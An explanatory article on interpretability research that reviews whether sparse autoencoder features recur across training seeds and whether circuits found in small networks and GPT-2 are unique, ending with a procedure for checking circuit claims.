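Researchers can't build known features into an existing language model, but they can repeat the search for features. If an SAE finds directions that belong to the model, another SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. The usual test is to train several SAEs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training, and count how many latents from one run have a close match in the others.

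### How to match two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 3,000 in another. Researchers therefore compare directions. Suppose two runs learn three latents each, with these cosine similarities between them:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | −0.60 |

A common rule counts a latent as returning if some direction in the other dictionary has a similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. By this rule A, B and C all return, although A and B share the match P. A stricter rule pairs the latents one to one and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. This pairs A with P, B with R and C with Q, so only A and C return. Researchers can also require a match between the encoder directions, which help determine when a latent activates. If the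 encoder directions of C and Q have a similarity of only 0.5, only A returns. The share of latents that return is therefore 100%, 67% or 33%, depending on the rule.

With many runs, each latent has its own return rate. A latent with a match in 57 of 95 other runs has a rate of 0.6.

### Why the estimates range from 30% to 75%

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) counted a latent as returning only if it had a one-to-one match in both the encoder and the decoder. With a different seed, only 30% of latents returned in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, and 42% returned in SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

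Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its similarity to its counterpart in another run was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

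Gerasimov and colleagues found much more agreement. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2, and the average return rate was about 0.75. Roughly half the latents were stable, meaning they returned in at least 95% of the other runs. About a tenth were unstable, meaning they returned in at most 5%.

The two headline figures measure similar things, since an average return rate is the expected share of latents found in one other run. But the Llama dictionaries were eight times as large, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries generally overlap less. The teams also studied different models and different places inside them.

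The matching rule probably accounts for part of the gap too, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. They also let several latents share a match, but this matters less in practice than in the example above, since the set of matched latents hardly changed when they switched to one-to-one pairs. Model and dictionary size can't explain the whole gap, however. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia-160M, and in one layer 57% of the latents returned in at least 95% of runs, already well above the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in a single comparison.

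Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In GPT-2, 76–81% of latents were stable in SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. But the ReLU SAEs explained less of the variance (83–86%, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE). Longer training made TopK SAEs more stable only up to a point, and about 8% of their latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

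### What the stable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable latents to see how much each kind mattered. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected reconstruction and made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

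Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different things. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mention spelling, such as words that start with "wr", while stable latents more often respond to phrases such as "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of descriptions of stable ones.

The return rate also distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, which description scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had descriptions that predicted their activity well. The agreement between seeds therefore depends on something GPT-2 learned in training.

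### When a region returns but its axes do not

Unstable latents can still reflect real structure in a model's activity. Suppose part of that activity varies within a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with three latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild every point in the plane. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the plane returns in the second SAE but none of the individual latents do.

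Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also approximated the unstable latents in other runs well. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another. However, the shared region is large. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents occupied about 450–500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while equally large sets of stable latents occupied about 620.

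They then planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 in general positions and 20 confined to a shared plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run. The 20 in the plane had a return rate of only about 0.25, although the SAEs partly recovered the region those features shared.

This experiment limits what researchers can conclude when a latent fails to return. The researchers had put 20 real directions in the plane, but the SAEs could not identify them. In a language model, an SAE may draw arbitrary axes through a real region, or it may miss true axes that the region contains. In both cases, the evidence supports a claim about the region better than a claim about one latent in it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

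### Crowding and training data

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of stability in a single run. The researchers trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and compared latents that returned in both other runs with latents that returned in neither. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one latent of each kind, choosing by crowding identified the one that returned about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often a latent was active and 87% for six measures combined.

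Crowded latents returned, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They had thought that an isolated direction would have to appear in every run, while a crowded region would leave more freedom to rotate. The matches seem genuine, even though a latent in a crowded region can easily have some direction within the 0.7 threshold, whether or not it is the same feature. The matched latents were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation with them. This check covers only latents that returned, so it does not explain why the others did not.

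The number of latents active at a time made an even larger difference. With 64 active, 64% of latents returned in both other runs. This fell to 56% with 128 active and 3.4% with 256. Most latents were dead with 256 active, but even among those still in use, only about 16% returned.

The amount of training data also affects how many features return, even when reconstruction hardly changes. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents matched the larger run's by Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. The share rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million.

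The comparison varies the data but not the seed, so it may overstate the agreement. Matches are easier to find when both SAEs start from the same seed. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the seeds were different.

### When only one sparse division is possible

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which the random seed should not affect which features are found. Even with a fixed dictionary, a vector may have more than one sparse description. For example, three equally long arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so the first two at strength 1 give the same vector as the third at strength −1. An SAE that allows negative activations could use either description.

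A dictionary's spark is the smallest number of its directions among which one is a combination of the others. The three arrows have a spark of 3. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that if the spark is greater than 2K, no vector has two descriptions that each use at most K directions. The arrows meet this condition for K = 1 but not for K = 2.

The dictionary itself can also be unique. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that if the spark condition holds and the data are varied enough, any other dictionary that rebuilds the data equally sparsely contains the same directions, apart from their order and scale. The data must be varied because if red objects are always triangles, no method can separate the two features. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the theorem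 to noisy data.

SAE training does not guarantee these conditions. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) argues that runs disagree because the training loss does not enforce the property that the paper's uniqueness theorem requires, so tuning cannot remove the disagreement. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that even if every run learned the same dictionary, different encoders could still activate different latents on the same input. They propose measuring agreement in both the dictionaries and the active latents, and they made SAEs more consistent by changing the design and training.

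In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent case for true units. They assume that a model's activations are sums of at most K features from a well-behaved dictionary. They prove that no other such dictionary of the same size can describe the activations exactly with K active features, and that a smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least 2K active features.

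Their proof also requires feature strengths to vary freely. If "red" and "triangle" always had a strength of 1, a single latent for red triangles could replace the separate latents for the two features. If red is sometimes twice as strong as triangle, the activations no longer lie along one direction, so a single latent cannot represent them.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature and don't reconstruct activations exactly. Peng and colleagues prove that, for such SAEs, a near-optimal dictionary should contain the most common features first, given suitable data and the right number of active latents. Many features in a small dictionary should then also appear in every larger one. In their tests, about 70% of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 latents had a match in SAEs of each of five larger sizes, up to about 131,000 latents. These results fit the theory but don't prove its assumption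 that activations are sums of a few features.

### Fidelity and stability within one dictionary

The spark is hard to calculate because it involves checking an enormous number of combinations. Hu, Cao and colleagues use a simpler condition based on coherence, the largest similarity between any two directions, ignoring its sign. Each vector has only one description with at most K active units if:

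coherence < 1 / (2K − 1)

For K = 20 the limit is 1/39, or about 0.026, so every pair of directions must be within 1.5 degrees of a right angle. This is barely possible in a large dictionary. In any arrangement of 200,000 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, at least one pair will have a similarity of about 0.021 or more, so the condition cannot hold for any K above 24.

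Hu, Cao and colleagues instead measure how close a dictionary comes to meeting the condition. They set aside the most similar pairs of directions and the inputs with the most active units, keeping the same share of pairs as of inputs. Their stability score is the largest share they can keep with the condition still met. They also score fidelity, the share of variance in the activations that the units explain. A perfect set of units would score 100% on both.

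Neurons had high fidelity, since they account for an MLP block's output exactly, but low stability. Existing SAEs for Gemma and Llama models were generally more stable but less faithful. The researchers' own design, BiJumpReLU, activates a latent when its reading is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. These are the average scores for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using text from Wikipedia:

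| SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, a public collection, 16,000 latents | 72% | 68% |
| ReLU | 75% | 86% |
| TopK, 20 active | 80% | 85% |
| TopK, 50 active | 89% | 39% |
| JumpReLU | 95% | 98% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97% | 99.8% |

"Stability" here means that the units in one dictionary are easy to tell apart, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues use the word to mean that units return under another seed. A score just below 100% does not guarantee unique descriptions, because with about 221,000 latents, a score of 99.8% still leaves out roughly 50 million pairs of directions.

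The score also depends heavily on how many units are active at once. Directions chosen at random in 2,304 dimensions would score about 78% with 20 active and 37% with 50, not far below the 85% and 39% of the trained TopK SAEs. Most of these SAEs' score therefore comes from the number of active units and the size of the space rather than from what the SAEs have learned. However, Hu, Cao and colleagues found that SAEs with higher stability tended to have latents with more consistent meanings, with a correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of model, dataset and SAE type, though they judged only ten latents at each place they studied.

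### Errors that return every time

A latent can return in every run and still describe the model badly, because all the runs use the same method and can make the same mistake. For example, every run might learn the same compound latent for red triangles, or the same latent for words starting with "s" that doesn't activate on "short".

Runs can also agree because they share incidental parts of the set-up. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so matches between those SAEs may be partly artificial. Most seed studies also present the same text in the same order to every run. Lim and colleagues say this probably makes their dictionaries easier to match, but they have not tested a different order.

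Agreement is more convincing when more of the set-up changes. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text, using activations from models that turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched across any two collections. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, most pairs of collections had no matching directions, and no pair had more than 15% matching. The shared features are therefore unlikely to come from quirks of one dataset, but they all came from SAEs, so they could still reflect errors common to that method.

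Two matched latents may have different effects on the model. The activity check by Lim and colleagues shows that matched latents respond to the same tokens. To find out whether they also affect the model's output in the same way, researchers would have to change each one and compare the effects.

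## Checking whether a circuit is the only one

Repeating a search can't show that a circuit is the only one that works, because the discovery method may find the same one of several good circuits every time. The most direct check is to list and test every possible explanation, but this is practical only in very small networks.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues tried this with networks that compute logic functions such as XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Different combinations of simpler gates can compute XOR, for example "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". A full explanation includes the gates the network uses and the neurons they correspond to.

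The researchers tested every possible circuit, kept those that still computed XOR without error, and looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched each algorithm's variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits with no errors | 85 |
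| Consistent readings of those circuits | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithms with perfect causal alignment | Both of the two tested |
| Perfect matches between those algorithms and parts of the network | 159 |

One circuit can have many readings because a neuron's activation can take many values, while a gate's output is only 0 or 1. The researcher has to choose a cut-off above which the activation counts as 1. In another XOR network, a cut-off of −0.003 makes one neuron a NAND gate, because its activation is above that value unless both inputs are 1. A cut-off of 0.321 makes the same neuron a NOR gate, because its activation is above that value only if both inputs are 0. One circuit in this network has 24 consistent readings, 12 for each cut-off.

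These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Some of the 85 circuits may be larger versions of others, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Some readings also differ only in cases that never arise on normal inputs. For example, two of the 24 disagree about the output neuron only when both of its inputs are 0. A researcher could create that case by replacing one activation with its value from another input, and might then rule out one reading. But such swaps don't always leave a single explanation. When Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on this network, four had perfect causal alignment.

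The number of explanations also increased quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute up to four functions at once reduced the number, probably because the network had fewer neurons available for each function. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

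### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for a second circuit that avoids the first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Their method learns which connections between attention heads and MLP blocks to keep. Once it has found a circuit, a penalty discourages it from choosing the same connections again. Each circuit has to perform the task with all other connections set to zero.

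Researchers found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both scored the correct name higher than the incorrect one in every test sentence, although they shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. For each of eight other benchmarks, the two circuits shared 5–11% of their combined connections, and both were at least 91% accurate.

Chen and colleagues explain this by the number of possible circuits. With just 40 connections, there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20, so many of these choices will add up to nearly the same output. They prove that several faithful circuits with little overlap exist under certain assumptions, including that the connections' effects add up approximately linearly.

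However, low overlap doesn't show that the circuits work independently. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 leaves 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about chance. Either the few shared connections matter a lot, or the rest of the model disrupts the second circuit.

Other results from the same study suggest that the shared connections do matter. After 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, and those 11 alone were over 90% accurate. Three of them, which form a path through the first MLP block and one attention head, reached 86.7% by themselves. When Chen and colleagues banned all three, their method could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They found good circuits without these connections only after they separated the sentences by the order of the names. They conclude that no connection is indispensable, but the circuits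 for the mixed set of sentences do seem to share a common core.

The overlap between circuits also depends on how researchers define the behaviour. With another discovery method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when they only had to select the right name, but 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Similarly, tiny networks had fewer possible explanations when they were trained on several functions, which is a more demanding task.

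### Alternatives within a group of neurons

An essay from Goodfire describes how removing 18 neurons made a language model answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies how much of such a group is necessary, using three smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

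Each question required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France, then to France's capital. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a question that asked only for the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France", in 28 of 32 cases. The smallest subset of these neurons that could change the model's preference had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

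Such alternatives were more common when the model's original preference was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results. The search covered only the 12 selected neurons, so there could be more alternatives elsewhere in the model.

### How the analyst's choices change the answer

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects. The answer could matter in law, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale combined published options for the discovery method, ablation, replacement activations, metric, size threshold, prompts and seed. Of the resulting 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A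 fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components.

The median overlap between pairs of circuits was only 4%, and 73% of pairs led to different statements. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, to late layers. Using the same metric throughout reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but 59% of pairs still disagreed.

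Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered circuits disagreed at a rate of 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random circuits, so the discovered circuits contain information about the model. Before controlling for size, they had seemed less consistent than random ones because large random circuits include every component and all lead to the same statement.

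The rate of 0.2746 also averages over circuits of very different sizes. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, while the rate for smaller sizes ranged from 0.34 to 0.58. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and just over half of the circuits came from one of the four metrics.

### When different circuits do the same thing

Circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model must copy an earlier word to continue a repeated sequence. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

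Circuits for words of different frequencies overlapped slightly less than circuits for words of the same frequency. This might suggest that models copy rare and common words in different ways. To find out, the researchers started with the connections that appeared for every frequency and added those that appeared for only one. If the added connections are specialised, they should help mainly with words of that frequency:

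transfer efficiency = average gain at other frequencies / gain at the original frequency

In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 at the original frequency and 0.733 at the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The other models had transfer efficiencies between 81% and 96%. In all but the smallest model, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

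To check that the test doesn't always give high scores, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. Depending on a cue at the start, each model had to copy from the prompt or give an answer it had memorised. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21% and had a transfer efficiency of about zero. The test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in this simple case.

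This is strong evidence that one mechanism copies both rare and common words, but it doesn't show that every task has only one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from variants of the same task can work poorly on each other's examples, and that a single circuit can combine two mechanisms and still be about as faithful as separate circuits for each.

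Mahale's circuits did not seem interchangeable either. Two circuits agreed on which examples they answered correctly barely more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This may be partly because many of the circuits performed badly. A third of them had only ten connections, and circuits that small were right only about half the time. By contrast, every circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. But the kappa was also low for Mahale's largest, most accurate circuits, so poor performance can't be the whole explanation.

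### A guarantee against changes in the data

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a way to guarantee that parts of a circuit don't depend on a few particular examples. They delete each example with probability p, run the discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They certify a part as belonging to the circuit if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of runs, and as not belonging if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise, they treat the part as undecided and leave it out of the circuit.

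The guarantee covers up to r changes to the set of examples, where each change adds, removes or replaces one. A run that happens to delete all r changed examples gives the same result as before, and the probability of this is pʳ. The share of runs that include a part can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. Most runs will still include it if:

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used a p of 0.6 and a τ of 0.95. One change could then lower the share from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority, but two changes could lower it to 31%. The guarantee therefore covers one change in a set of 50 images. If the share did fall to 55%, it would be too low for the method to certify the part again on the new images.

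For GPT-2 Small, the guarantees covered between 8 and 59 changes in sets of 100 prompts, all with 99.9% confidence. The larger guarantees required deleting 99% of the prompts, which left an average of one prompt per run.

Running the discovery method 1,000 times would normally take about 1,000 times as long as running it once. For one image classifier, the researchers reduced this to 2.4 times by saving and reusing each image's scores. The certified circuits were also smaller. On indirect object identification, the best one used 12.9% of GPT-2's connections, while the ordinary method's circuit used 30%. Both circuits were 100% accurate.

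The results for images are harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A circuit that labelled everything "crocodile" would score 100% for crocodiles, so high accuracy on this test is not evidence that the circuit behaves like the model. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, although the full model was only 7% accurate.

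The certificate applies only to changes in the examples. A different metric, ablation or discovery method could still give a different circuit, and even a stable circuit might be one of many that explain the behaviour.

### A practical procedure

These studies suggest a way to check a circuit before making claims about it:

1. List the reasonable choices of prompts, ablation, metric and threshold, and decide in advance how a circuit will lead to a claim.
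2. Extract circuits under each combination of choices. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions per condition, keeping only the connections that appear in most of them.
3. Report which connections and conclusions persist, and how many analyses failed to produce a usable circuit. Mahale suggests relying on a claim only if a large share of the analyses support it. The loosest standard in that study was 80%, and the most common claim reached 41%.
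4. Compare the results with random circuits of the same size, separately for each size.
5. Test each circuit on inputs from the other conditions, to see whether differences in its connections affect what it does.
6. Replace the circuit's activations with values from other questions of the same kind, to see whether they carry information about the particular question.

Step 6 is necessary because a circuit can easily outperform random ones in ablation tests without being specific to the question. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero while a small model answered questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the correct answer fell by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries also changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same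 for every question. The model relied on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they helped it distinguish one capital from another. Ablating the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani found also did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size, even though those circuits were barely task-specific.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to help people predict or control a network. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Chen and colleagues also think circuit discovery is still worthwhile, as long as researchers treat each circuit as one way of performing the task instead of the only one.

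Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which predict the same result for every experiment, two circuits may match only on the inputs that researchers have tried. Someone who uses one circuit to predict a model's behaviour in a new situation needs to know whether the others give the same prediction. Matching predictions may not be enough for controlling a model. If a company disables one circuit to stop the model from giving dangerous instructions, another might still produce them. An auditor may also be unable to tell which part of the model was responsible for a decision if equally defensible analyses attribute it to different parts.

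Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not leave a unique one in their networks. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest stricter rules, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any part out. But they accept that a unique explanation may be impossible to find.

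Researchers can still make claims about what the surviving circuits have in common. In the copying task, the connections that appeared for every word frequency included a well-known mechanism in which some heads record the previous token and others use that record to find which token came next. The largest model had 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of the second group, and all 25 were part of the circuit at every frequency.
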